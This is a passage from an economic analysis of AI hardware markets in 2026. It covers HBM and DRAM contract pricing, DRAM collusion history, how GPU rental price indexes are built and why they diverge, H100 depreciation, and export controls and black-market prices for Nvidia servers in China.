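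None of these companies has published its prices, but reported figures suggest that prices vary even within the HBM4 generation. According to 권's report, the analyst Son In-jun of Eugene Investment said in early October that Samsung's contracts were settling between about $4 and the high $4s per gigabit, while some of SK Hynix's volumes had risen only to the low $3s. Neither company has confirmed the figures. If they're right, the same amount of HBM4 could cost one customer a third more than another, depending on the supplier, the specification and when they made the deal. DDR5 buyers would respond to such a gap by switching to the cheaper maker, but HBM buyers can't because that maker has already sold its stacks.

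Accelerator designers have responded by using less memory per chip. In *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, 董 (2026) reports that SK Hynix said customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, and that some might move from 12-layer to eight-layer stacks to build more accelerators. Buyers economise this way when they can't substitute another product. Total demand for wafers doesn't fall much if the memory saved on one accelerator goes into the next.

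### Paying for memory five years ahead

Large customers have also begun to buy conventional DRAM on terms that look more like HBM contracts. In January 2026, SemiMedia reported that Samsung and SK Hynix were moving sales from long-term to quarterly contracts, which let them raise prices more often. By mid-2026, after prices had more than quadrupled, makers were signing five-year contracts with customers.

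Micron's agreements are the best documented. Its first 16, announced in June, oblige customers to pay for fixed volumes whether or not they take them, typically until the end of 2030. They covered about 20% of its DRAM volume. Four very large customers signed, along with three medium-sized ones and nine smaller car-industry firms. Most of the larger agreements set a ceiling at the market price of spring 2026 and a floor that would keep Micron's gross margin above the peak of any earlier boom. With a market price m, a ceiling C and a floor F, the customer pays

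p = min(C, max(F, m))

If the ceiling is 100 and the floor is 60, a customer pays 100 when the market price is 130 and 60 when the market price is 40. Only Micron and its customers know the actual ceiling and floor. The customers also promised $22 billion in deposits and other guarantees, including about $18 billion in cash that Micron will return later in the term.

By the end of September, Micron had 26 agreements, $32 billion in customer guarantees and about $150 billion in minimum future revenue, according to *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026). Customers had already committed to over 75% of its 2027 output. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK Hynix has signed similar agreements with 14 customers, covering more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. The company considers its DRAM and HBM effectively sold out until 2029, counting requests still under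 discussion. Nvidia also cited multi-year memory contracts as a main reason for the latest rise in its supplier commitments, according to *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화* (박, 2026).

These ceilings make the survey average harder to interpret. DRAMeXchange's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases; Server DRAM Contract Prices Expected to Rise* (2026) predicted that from the third quarter, server memory price increases would fall mainly on customers without agreements and on extra volumes not covered by them. If half of all volumes are already at their ceiling price and the average rises by 12.5%, prices for the other half must rise by 25%. A small buyer without an agreement who budgets for the published average would cover only half of its price increase.

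Small buyers pay more partly because of the ceiling and partly because large buyers' volumes are guaranteed. When supply falls short, a customer with a guaranteed volume at a capped price has little reason to use less, so other customers have to. If contract customers hold 50 of 100 units and supply falls five units short, the other customers lose 10% of their memory instead of everyone losing 5%, and their price has to rise until they buy that much less. Large buyers do pay the higher price on whatever they order beyond the agreement, and many have ordered more anyway.

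American cloud companies have stockpiled some of that memory. A processor shortage delayed server assembly in the second quarter of 2026, so their DRAM stocks grew, but they kept buying because they expected memory to be scarcer in 2027. TrendForce expected the supply of server memory modules to grow only 15–20% that year, much less than shipments of the processors that need them. As with oil, stocking up early raises the price now but should reduce the later rise.

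OpenAI's deal with Samsung and SK Hynix received more attention than any of these contracts. In October 2025 it signed letters of intent with the two Korean companies for Stargate, its data centre programme, and the companies said demand could reach 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. That figure was a target for later in the decade, and a letter of intent doesn't oblige anyone to buy. World output was then a little over two million wafers a month by common estimates, and some commentators wrongly concluded that OpenAI had bought 40% of the world's supply.

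The later agreements also leave no room for a purchase on that scale from SK Hynix before 2029. The company had less than 29% of the DRAM market in the third quarter of 2026, so the half of its capacity that 14 customers share is around a seventh of the world's. SK Hynix described them only as major customers, including large cloud companies, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's letter became one of the contracts. The announcement may still have led other buyers to hurry, since it came at the start of the quarter for which TrendForce raised its forecast twice.

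All this has made memory a very large part of hyperscalers' spending. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68% of* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage chips will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when total spending rises by half. If so, their spending on memory would more than double and their spending on everything else would fall by about 9%. That fall seems inconsistent with Nvidia's forecast of 70% growth, even allowing for the memory inside its accelerators, so the 68% estimate is probably too high. But even 47% is hard to reconcile with the idea that these companies' size lets them push memory prices down.

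### Collusion or shortage

DRAM makers have fixed prices before. Samsung, Hynix (now SK Hynix), Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty in the United States between 2004 and 2006 to a conspiracy that ran from 1999 to 2002. They were fined about $730 million in total, including $300 million for Samsung, and several executives went to prison. Micron also took part but avoided prosecution by cooperating. In 2010 the European Commission found that ten makers had colluded and fined nine of them a total of €331 million. The American case named Dell, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, Apple, IBM and Gateway as victims, so buying in large volumes did not protect customers from price fixing.

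In a later case, filed in 2018, American consumers alleged that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had coordinated to restrain supply while prices rose from 2016 onwards. A federal court dismissed the suit, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022. The judges found that the companies' similar behaviour was just as consistent with each pursuing its own interest in a market where all of them can watch one another. Companies that independently decide to expand cautiously have not made the kind of agreement to restrict output that American law forbids.

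There is now some evidence that memory makers are being cautious about supply. TrendForce wrote of "disciplined production cuts" in the older DRAM used in televisions and similar products. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports that Micron's phone and PC division shipped less memory in a quarter when its margin was 88%. 권 and 박 (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* that SK Hynix plans to build the shells of new factories early but open their cleanrooms in stages and install equipment as demand requires. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect leading makers' supply to shrink by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters.

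That last claim is hard to reconcile with the makers' own plans. SK Hynix expects to ship around 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the third, and Micron expected the whole industry's shipments to grow by more than 20% in 2026. Han's sources may be describing the supply left for distributors and smaller customers after contract customers take theirs. The cuts in older DRAM also seem to come mostly from moving capacity to server memory rather than from idling machines. These companies are increasing total output, which a cartel would normally reduce.

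High margins don't prove collusion either. In the textbook model of a few firms that choose their output independently, due to the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, the average margin over marginal cost is

margin = HHI ÷ (10,000 × e)

where e is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. With DRAM's index of about 2,800 and customers who cut back by only 0.35%, the margin is 80%, the same as SK Hynix's operating margin in the third quarter of 2026. Accounting margins aren't quite the margins in the model, and nobody has a good estimate of e in this market. The calculation only establishes that three firms facing desperate customers don't need a secret agreement to earn that much.

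The last slump is the strongest evidence that demand is the main cause of high prices. The same three companies dominated DRAM in 2023, when SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won for the year and Micron at one point sold memory for less than it cost to make. If having so few makers were enough to keep prices high, prices should have stayed high then. Demand changed between 2023 and 2026, growing faster than anyone could build factories. Having few competitors probably does help explain why the makers built so little after the slump, but price surveys can't separate that kind of restraint from ordinary fear of another glut.

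Memory makers have reason to fear overbuilding. A new factory takes years to build, so companies tend to order several in a boom, and they all open after demand has cooled. Prices then collapse because a factory, once built, is worth running at almost any price above its running costs. Such slumps helped bankrupt Germany's Qimonda in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, which is a large part of why only three big makers are left.

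### When the new factories open

All three memory makers are building factories again. Micron expects the first wafers from a new factory in Idaho in mid-2027, from a second one there in late 2028, and from New York around 2030. It is also taking over an existing site in Taiwan that should ship memory in 2027. SK Hynix will have its M15X plant at full capacity by the end of 2026 and plans to start production at its first Yongin factory in 2027. Its management warns that supply won't grow as much as factory space, since HBM uses up wafers and each new process yields a smaller gain in bits. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030, and Micron can't say when it will end. Both companies were negotiating long contracts when they made these statements, so they had an incentive to sound pessimistic about supply.

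Chinese makers could end the shortage sooner, because they sell less now and so would lose less revenue if prices fell. So far CXMT, whose market share roughly doubled to 9% in a year, has raised its prices as its rivals have. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* names CXMT and SK Hynix as leaders of catch-up price increases for phone memory. A small producer that can sell everything it makes gains nothing by undercutting its rivals. That could change once CXMT's new factories open, and EconoTimes reports that most of the capacity China plans to add should be available within two years.

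The five-year agreements have operated only in a rising market, where the price ceiling saves customers money, so a fall in prices would be their first real test. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, argues that long contracts are replacing the industry's cycle of boom and bust, at least for now. If the market price drops below the floor, however, customers will be paying more than competitors who never signed. According to Fortune (2026), customers who abandon their agreements with Micron lose their deposits. Customers' guarantees amount to about a fifth of the minimum revenue they have promised, so if Micron could claim nothing beyond the guarantees, customers would save money by leaving once memory was more than a fifth cheaper than the floor. DRAM prices fell by much more than a fifth in earlier slumps.

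## Evidence from rental prices: what an hour on a GPU costs

Several firms publish average prices for a GPU-hour, and some update them daily, so outsiders know more about rents than about what anyone pays for an accelerator or a stack of HBM. But the averages differ: in mid-October 2026, one for the H100 was $2.74 an hour and another was $3.53. The averages also leave out most of the computing in use, because the largest users own their chips or rent them under private contracts that last for years.

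### Ways to rent a GPU

An on-demand customer pays a posted hourly rate and can stop at any time. In cloud computing, a "spot" hour is cheaper, but the cloud company can take the GPU back at short notice. A customer with a reservation or a longer contract commits to a fixed period and often pays part of the price in advance.

Customers who accept interruptions pay much less for GPU time. *Spotlight* (2026), a paper on training models with spot GPUs, collected H100 prices from Amazon, Google and Microsoft in June 2026. On-demand hours averaged $10.08 and spot hours $2.87. But customers can't count on getting the cheaper hours. *ShuntServe* (2026) monitored one of Amazon's western US regions for six days in March 2026 and found spot H100s available only 28.64% of the time and no B200s at all.

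Most of the money is in contracts. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the market into three parts: rentals of under three months, contracts of three months to about three years, and deals of four to five years. Start-ups and smaller AI laboratories mostly sign for one to three years. The large laboratories dominate the longest deals, which often cover 50 or 100 megawatts (roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs).

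Nobody publishes exact figures for how much revenue comes from each way of paying. *Agora* (2025) surveyed the price lists of ten cloud companies and noted that they don't include this breakdown. CoreWeave told investors before it went public in 2025 that committed contracts had brought in 96% of its 2024 revenue. The share is presumably much lower at companies like Runpod, which specialise in short rentals.

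### The H100 from shortage to glut and back

SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* comes with the longest public price history for the H100. The composite averages prices across clouds and marketplaces. The contract column shows the middle half of the prices in SemiAnalysis's survey, for customers who typically pay 25% in advance.

| Period | Composite, $ per hour | One-year contract, $ per hour |
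|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 |
| Q1 2024 | 5.78 | 2.50–3.10 |
| Q4 2024 | 3.91 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Q2 2025 | 3.34 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | | 2.10–2.70 |

During the 2023 shortage, the composite was more than twice the typical one-year price. Both then fell for two years as new sellers arrived. TrendForce, relaying a Financial Times report, says that smaller providers led the price cuts in 2025 while the hyperscalers kept their rates largely unchanged. (Amazon was a partial exception, since it cut its on-demand H100 price by 44% that June.)

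The midpoint price for one-year H100 rental contracts rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although most people in the industry had expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell GPUs arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise partly to demand from AI agents and open models. It also cites the memory shortage, which made new servers so expensive that some operators postponed or abandoned their plans, reducing the supply of GPU hours for rent.

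The composite barely moved over the same five months, even though it includes some contract prices. On-demand H100s were sold out by February, but their posted prices had hardly changed. Providers usually set an on-demand price and rarely revise it, so when demand rises, the machines run out before the price rises. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. A customer in that position could not rent at the index price of $2.80.

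The H100's rental price has since risen and fallen. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the compute trading platform Ornn put it at $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026, up 22% in a month. The mid-October figure of $2.74 came from an index of completed neocloud rentals. That index had risen 4.6% in 30 days, so it must have been near $2.62 in mid-September. If the two measures are comparable, most of the late-summer increase reversed within about ten days.

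B200 rents have climbed much further. The venture investor Tunguz reports that the price on Ornn's index rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) reports that it was $8.92 by early December, so the price nearly quadrupled in nine months.

Meanwhile the price of AI output fell. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, takes this as a sign that AI companies' costs increasingly exceed what they can charge. That doesn't follow from the two prices alone. The computing cost of a token (a word or part of a word that a model produces) is

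cost per token = rent per hour ÷ tokens per hour

If a GPU's hourly rent rises 38% while better models and software triple the tokens it produces in an hour, the cost per token falls 54%. We would therefore need to know output per hour as well as rent to tell whether margins are shrinking.

### How the indexes are built

The main published measures differ in what they collect as well as in how they average it.

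| Index | What goes in | How the publisher combines it |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data | Prices from many rental platforms | Adjusts different H100 set-ups to one standard, daily |
| Ornn | Executed trades | A price for each type of chip |
| SemiAnalysis, one-year | Monthly survey of over 100 providers, buyers and sellers | Range from the 25th to the 75th percentile |
| SemiAnalysis, composite | Clouds, marketplaces and, for the H100, the contract survey | Hourly average that gives hyperscalers more weight |
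| CF Benchmarks | Neocloud quotes for the H100 | Filters outliers and requires a minimum number of sources |
| AIMultiple | Published on-demand, spot and reserved rates | Leaves out negotiated prices |
| Platts | US on-demand and interruptible prices | 16 daily assessments for four Nvidia chips |

Silicon Data (2025) launched its H100 index with 3.5 million price observations. CME Group (2026) chose this index and its B200 counterpart to settle futures. CME and several trading firms also own stakes in Silicon Data, according to The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*. Oil and other commodity benchmarks have similar conflicts of interest, but outsiders have few other sources for checking the GPU indexes.

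The newest entrant is Platts, which publishes Dated Brent. It began assessing GPU-hours on 1 December 2026, according to *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026). For each chip and type of service, it publishes one price per hour and another per million tokens of output. The token price depends on which model the GPU runs and how efficiently, so it raises a question of grade that the hourly price avoids.

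An average price can change even when no seller changes its price. Suppose an index covers ten neoclouds that all charge $3. If a hyperscaler charging $7 joins, a simple average rises to $3.36. SemiAnalysis designed its composite to resist such jumps, and it also rejects implausibly large moves from any one source. This second safeguard may initially reject a genuine price jump as an error. CF Benchmarks (2026) temporarily carries old quotes forward when new ones are missing, which also makes an index steadier but slower to reflect price changes.

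How a measure weights prices matters as much. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the two October figures. The $3.53 is the median of 36 advertised on-demand rates from 34 providers, so each listing counts equally. The $2.74 comes from completed rentals and gives more weight to larger ones. The 79-cent difference could arise even if no customer negotiated a discount off the list price. If nine small providers charge $3.50 and one large provider charges $2.60 and rents out 90% of the hours, the median advertised price is $3.50 and the average price paid per hour is $2.69.

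Neither figure includes most of the large private contracts. Sarı (2026) states in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* that AIMultiple's index excludes negotiated enterprise terms. SemiAnalysis tries to cover these contracts by asking buyers and sellers directly. It also arranges some rentals itself, which gives it better information than a website would but also a stake in the market it measures.

### Two oils and two indexes of one chip

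Rental price indexes for the same GPU have differed by a much larger percentage than the prices of Brent and WTI, which are different crudes from different places. Brent and WTI usually differ by $2 to $5 a barrel, or 3–8% of an oil price near $63.

| B200, $ per hour | Ornn | SemiAnalysis | Ornn higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 4.95 | 3.68 | 35% |
| Early September 2026 | 6.38 | 5.52 | 16% |
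| Early December 2026 | 8.92 | 6.62 | 35% |

The two indexes agree on the direction, but over the last three months Ornn's rose 40% and SemiAnalysis's only 20%. A start-up's GPU rent would have risen twice as much if it had followed Ornn's index instead of SemiAnalysis's.

The prices of closely related chips don't always move together either. The B300 is an upgraded B200 with more memory. In the last week of November, the B200's implied rental price rose 4.7% to $9.52 while the B300's fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). One week in a thin market doesn't prove much, but the B200's price has now been much higher in Ornn's index than in SemiAnalysis's in two different seasons.

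The indexes report different prices partly because they average different products, sellers and contract lengths. Traders can't narrow the gap by buying hours at SemiAnalysis's average and selling them at Ornn's, the way they can narrow a gap between Brent and WTI by shipping oil.

### Does an hour cost the same from every seller?

Some providers charge several times more than others for what looks like the same product. Published H100 rates in 2025 ranged from $1.79 to $10 an hour across 13 providers, according to *Trading AI Compute* by the investment firm Social Capital. In October 2026, IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which its publisher keeps up to date, listed rates from $1.49 to $6.98 across more than 15 providers.

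The type of company explains much of this spread. In September 2026, *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on AI tools for scientists, recorded hourly prices of $1.99 to $3.49 at Runpod, $6.88 at Amazon and $6.98 at Microsoft. Hyperscalers charged more during the glut of 2025 and still do in the shortage of 2026, so their premium looks structural, unlike the wartime gap between Brent and WTI crude.

A customer whose data and software are already at Amazon would have to move them to use a cheaper neocloud. Large customers rarely pay the hyperscalers' list price, so the premium they pay is probably smaller. A small customer without a discount may pay the full premium.

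H100s are also rented in different kinds of machines. Microsoft charged $6.98 an hour in September for a machine with one GPU, but *Spotlight* found that Microsoft charged $12.29 an hour per GPU in June for a machine with eight. The larger machine has much faster connections between GPUs and to other machines, and training a big model is impractical without them. Someone running a small model has no use for these connections, so the two prices are for different goods.

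Prices vary widely even within a single marketplace. *Deadline-Aware Online Scheduling for LLM Fine-Tuning with Spot Market Predictions* (2025) recorded prices for Nvidia's older A100 every half hour for ten days on Vast.ai, where many owners offer GPUs. The 90th-percentile price was about two-thirds higher than the median. Differences in reliability, memory and connection speed probably explain some of that gap, but it's surprisingly large for a marketplace where customers can compare offers side by side.

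Posted prices seem to differ little between American regions. Amazon charges $5.97 per H100-hour for Capacity Blocks, its prepaid reservations, in every US region it lists, including Virginia, Ohio and Oregon. Electricity costs would justify only a small difference. An H100 uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so doubling the power price from 6 to 12 cents a kilowatt-hour adds 9 cents to the cost of an hour.

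But a uniform price doesn't prove that there is a single market. Amazon sets these prices centrally, so when one region is short of GPUs, customers there have to wait. Power grids, by contrast, use local prices to handle local shortages. For GPU-hours, we would have to compare availability across the country, and six days of data from one region aren't enough to do that.

### When identical chips perform differently

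Two GPUs with the same model number don't do exactly the same amount of work in an hour. Manufacturing leaves small differences between them, and a GPU slows down when it gets hot. *PRISM* (2025) measured more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs in one organisation's clusters, from the V100 to the H200. When they ran the same kind of matrix multiplication, the basic operation in AI, their speeds varied by 1.64% to 14.04%. Speeds also varied by 0.98% to 6.46% between repeated runs on a typical GPU. Heat limits caused 76% of the changes in clock speed.

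Performance differs more across companies. Social Capital cites a study of 3,500 GPUs at 11 providers in which the performance of H100s varied by up to 34.5%, though most pairs of H100s will be closer than that. The range reflects differences in set-up and cooling as well as in the chips.

A customer can compare offers by dividing the hourly price by relative speed. At $2.74 an hour, a GPU that runs 14% slower effectively costs $3.19, and one that runs 34.5% slower costs $4.18. Performance can therefore explain prices that differ by a factor of about 1.5, but not by a factor of four or five.

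For large training runs, the average speed understates the problem. Thousands of GPUs exchange results after every step, so the faster ones have to wait for the slowest. A few slow GPUs can make a cluster worth much less than one would expect from its average speed, though a customer renting one GPU for an afternoon would hardly notice. Silicon Data sells a performance test, SiliconMark, that could become part of an agreed grade. But a GPU's value in a training run also depends on the other GPUs in the cluster, whereas crude oil is graded on its own density and sulphur content.

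### What a longer commitment costs

In October 2025, SemiAnalysis put H100 prices at $2.20 to $3.00 an hour on demand and $1.45 to $1.95 on one-year contracts, about a third less at the midpoints. By April 2026, Silicon Data's new forward curve indicated that long contracts were no longer necessarily cheaper than on-demand hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Data brings transparency to future GPU prices for enterprise CFOs* (2026). Some customers were paying extra to secure supply.

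The curve has two parts. A term rate is the hourly price of committing today for a given period. An implied forward rate is the price for a later period that makes the term rates consistent with each other. Ignoring interest, the implied rate for the second year is

second-year rate = 2 × two-year rate − one-year rate

If a one-year GPU rental contract costs $2.40 an hour and a two-year contract costs $2.60, the implied rate for the second year is $2.80. Silicon Data describes such implied rates as the industry's expectation of future prices, but they probably also include an insurance premium, as in electricity markets. In August 2026, longer contracts still had higher hourly rates than shorter ones.

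Prices in very large contracts follow a different pattern. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly revenue per megawatt that companies earn from deals of different lengths. The last column converts these figures to hourly prices using SemiAnalysis's ratio of about 480 GB300s per megawatt. The conversion is only approximate because the contracts cover different chips and services.

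| Deal | Length | Revenue per megawatt per year, $m | Approximate $ per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's short contracts | 3–6 months | about 40 | 9.50 |
| IREN's recent contracts | 3 years | over 20 | over 4.80 |
| Nvidia renting from IREN | 5 years | 18.2–18.7 | 4.30–4.40 |
| Nscale's average | 5 years | 13.45 | 3.20 |
| Microsoft renting from IREN | 5 years | 9.7 | 2.30 |

The first figure is close to late-November rental prices for the B200 and B300, which suggests that the conversion is reasonable. On these numbers, five-year customers pay between a quarter and just under half of the short-term price, which seems to contradict the forward curve.

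Timing explains some of the price difference between the long and short contracts. Microsoft signed its deal with IREN in November 2025, when rents were near their lowest, while CoreWeave's short contracts reflect 2026 prices. Comparing them therefore mixes the effect of contract length with that of a year of rising prices. The long deals are also far bigger, and a neocloud can borrow against five years of guaranteed income, so it has good reason to accept a lower price. The forward curve is based on the smaller rentals that platforms report.

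A fair comparison would need one seller's prices for the same chip on the same day. Without those prices, the safest conclusion is that the usual discount for a one- or two-year commitment shrank or disappeared in 2026, while customers able to commit to tens of thousands of GPUs for five years still got a lower price.

### Do new chips make old ones worthless?

The investor Michael Burry has argued that technology companies overstate their profits by spreading the cost of AI chips over too many years. He puts a GPU's realistic working life at two to three years. Gavin Baker of the investment firm Atreides, which has backed Silicon Data, thinks it could be ten to fifteen.

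Until October 2025, the rental data supported a view closer to Burry's. The midpoint price for one-year H100 contracts had fallen 44% since early 2023, or about 21% a year. If that decline had continued, the price in March 2026 would have been about $1.54 an hour instead of $2.35. By then some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier. A few renewals ran to 2028, so those customers expect to use the H100 until about six years after Nvidia launched it in 2022.

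An older chip's rent can rise even as the chip becomes more outdated. In early March 2026, according to Ornn's figures, renting an H200 cost 88% as much as renting a B200. Six weeks later it cost 64% as much, even though the H200's rent had risen by more than half. A shortage was pushing up both rents, but the B200's rose faster.

If two chips can do the same job, their rents should be roughly proportional to their speed:

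rent of old chip = k × rent of new chip

where k is the older chip's speed as a share of the newer one's. Suppose an H100 does half the work of a B200, and power, space and staff cost its owner $0.60 an hour. The H100 is then worth running as long as a B200 rents for more than $1.20. What makes an old chip worthless is an ample supply of new ones, and the launch of a new generation doesn't provide that by itself.

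Early buyers of H100s have already done well. Someone who rented one out on successive one-year contracts, signed each spring from 2023 to 2026 at the midpoint price, would collect about $85,000 over the four years, compared with a chip price of about $30,000. That assumes the GPU is never idle, and the owner also has to pay for power, staff and the rest of the server.

This is strong evidence against a two-to-three-year life for the H100. It doesn't support a life of ten to fifteen years, because no H100 is that old and rents have risen during an unusual shortage. The rent on a B200 bought in late 2026 also starts much higher, so it could fall further.

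### Who sets the price

Five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, and AI labs have reserved much of what neoclouds rent out. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis describes short-term rentals as largely leftover capacity. *How to Price a GPU Loan*, also from SemiAnalysis, says that rental deals are private and generally unpublished.

As with memory, a shortage mainly affects customers without contracts. If 90 of 100 GPUs are under long contracts and users want 5 more, total demand exceeds supply by only 5%, but demand for the other 10 GPUs rises by half. When Ornn's B200 price nearly quadrupled, the average user's cost rose by much less, because most users had fixed their price or owned the chips.

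Large users can also change how many GPUs are left for others to rent. Laboratories that renewed their old H100 contracts in early 2026 kept those GPUs off the market, which made it harder for everyone else to find one. SemiAnalysis considers one-year contracts the most sensitive measure of a shortage because they attract both ordinary customers and large ones that have run out of capacity elsewhere.

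The opposite happened in November, when Anthropic handed back GPUs it had been renting from SpaceX, and SpaceX cut its Blackwell rent from $15.50 an hour to about $11, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This is close to the kind of evidence that theory requires, in which a single large customer's decision is followed by a lower price for others. But the old rent was about 74% above Ornn's B200 price in early December, and the new one is still 23% above it. SpaceX may have been charging more than the market would pay once its main customer needed less.

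Reports from brokers point to a wider weakening. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in late November, and a later article, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, reported that start-ups were quietly trying to rent out capacity they had over-ordered. Index publishers disagree. Ornn recorded one small drop in on-demand rentals after new American limits on remote access to chips, and Silicon Data found no effect on demand, according to Сизов.

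Both accounts could be true for a while, because a start-up that sublets its GPUs through a broker doesn't post a rate, and posted rates tend to change after private ones. Steady indexes in early December are therefore weak evidence that rents aren't falling. The head of one neocloud, General Compute, told reporters that the remote-access limits might return about a gigawatt of computing to the market, which he called a lot but not enough for an extreme glut. At SemiAnalysis's ratio, a gigawatt powers around 480,000 GB300s.

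## Evidence from trade barriers: is there one world price?

A server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs leaves the factory at about $550,000, according to 财经杂志's *倒卖B300*, a Chinese business magazine's report on the black market. In late November 2026 the asking price in China was about $3 million, as 方 reported in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post. The United States bans exports of the B300 to China. If accelerators had one world price, the two figures would differ only by the cost of moving a server from one country to the other:

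price in China = price abroad × (1 + tariff) + shipping and delay

Shipping a server costs little compared with its value, and a month's delay at 12% interest adds about 1%. A price gap between two countries that is much larger than the tariff therefore has to come from limits on quantity. These limits raise the price inside the restricted country until enough buyers drop out, and whoever can get the goods across the border keeps the difference.

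### Permission from two governments

The United States began restricting sales of advanced accelerators to China in 2022, and Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for Chinese customers. In April 2025 Washington required a licence for one of them, the H20. The $4.5 billion charge that lowered Nvidia's margin in fiscal 2026 was for H20 stock and parts it had already ordered, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. Companies write down stock when they no longer expect to recover its cost, so Nvidia evidently did not expect buyers elsewhere to pay a worthwhile price for H20s. Washington granted some licences that August, but Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under them.

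Since January 2026, American officials have reviewed applications to export the faster H200 to China case by case. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) lists conditions including third-party testing and safeguards against remote use by prohibited parties. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they must go through inspection in the United States, where they incur a 25% import tariff, or $7,500 on a $30,000 chip.

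Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But besides an American export licence, each buyer needs an import licence from Beijing, which wants companies to rely less on American technology and issues licences case by case. Washington reportedly allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which have to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

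Actual sales were small. The first shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion of data centre revenue in the July quarter, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). In the October quarter Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, by then interim chief executive, didn't explain why.

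Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $25,000 each, the chips would have cost $15 billion, while Nvidia's licensed sales over the two quarters came to less than $3.3 billion. Either the count is too high or most of the chips reached Hong Kong other than through those sales.

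Chinese companies can still buy weaker products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security also added export controls on certain types of HBM, a kind of memory. These controls make it harder for Chinese chip designers to build their own accelerators.

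### Prices inside China

No exchange or survey firm publishes a reliable Chinese price for restricted chips. The available figures come from dealers, journalists and one university. The table converts yuan at 6.7 to the dollar.

| Product | Date | Price in China | Price per GPU | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX Pro 5500 card | October 2026 | about $11,700 | $11,700 | List value of reported orders |
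| H200 card | October 2026 | 437,350 yuan | $65,000 | University procurement notice |
| H200 server | Late October 2026 | over 6m yuan | $112,000 | Offer described by one person |
| B300 server | About December 2025 | 4m yuan | $75,000 | Interviews with dealers |
| B300 server | April 2026 | 5.5–7m yuan | $103,000–131,000 | Quotes described by traders |
| B300 server | June 2026 | over 8m yuan | $149,000 | Trade press |
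| B300 server | 10 October 2026 | over 17m yuan | $317,000 | Quotes in Shenzhen |
| B300 server | Late November 2026 | up to $3.4m | $425,000 | Press inquiries in Shenzhen |

The price per GPU is the server's price divided by eight, so it includes part of the cost of the server's other components. The December figure comes from dealers who spoke to the Financial Times. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) gives the November figure and puts the markup at five to six times American prices.

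The ban alone can't explain the size of the gap, because it was already in force in December 2025, when the gap was smaller. A B300 server then cost about $600,000 in China, around 50% more than the American price of around $400,000 that 快科技 gave the following June. The premium was much smaller if the factory price was already $550,000. During 2026 the United States acted against smuggling routes and told sellers that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need a licence. Demand also rose, as it did everywhere. The premium seems to depend on both how many servers reach China and how badly buyers want them.

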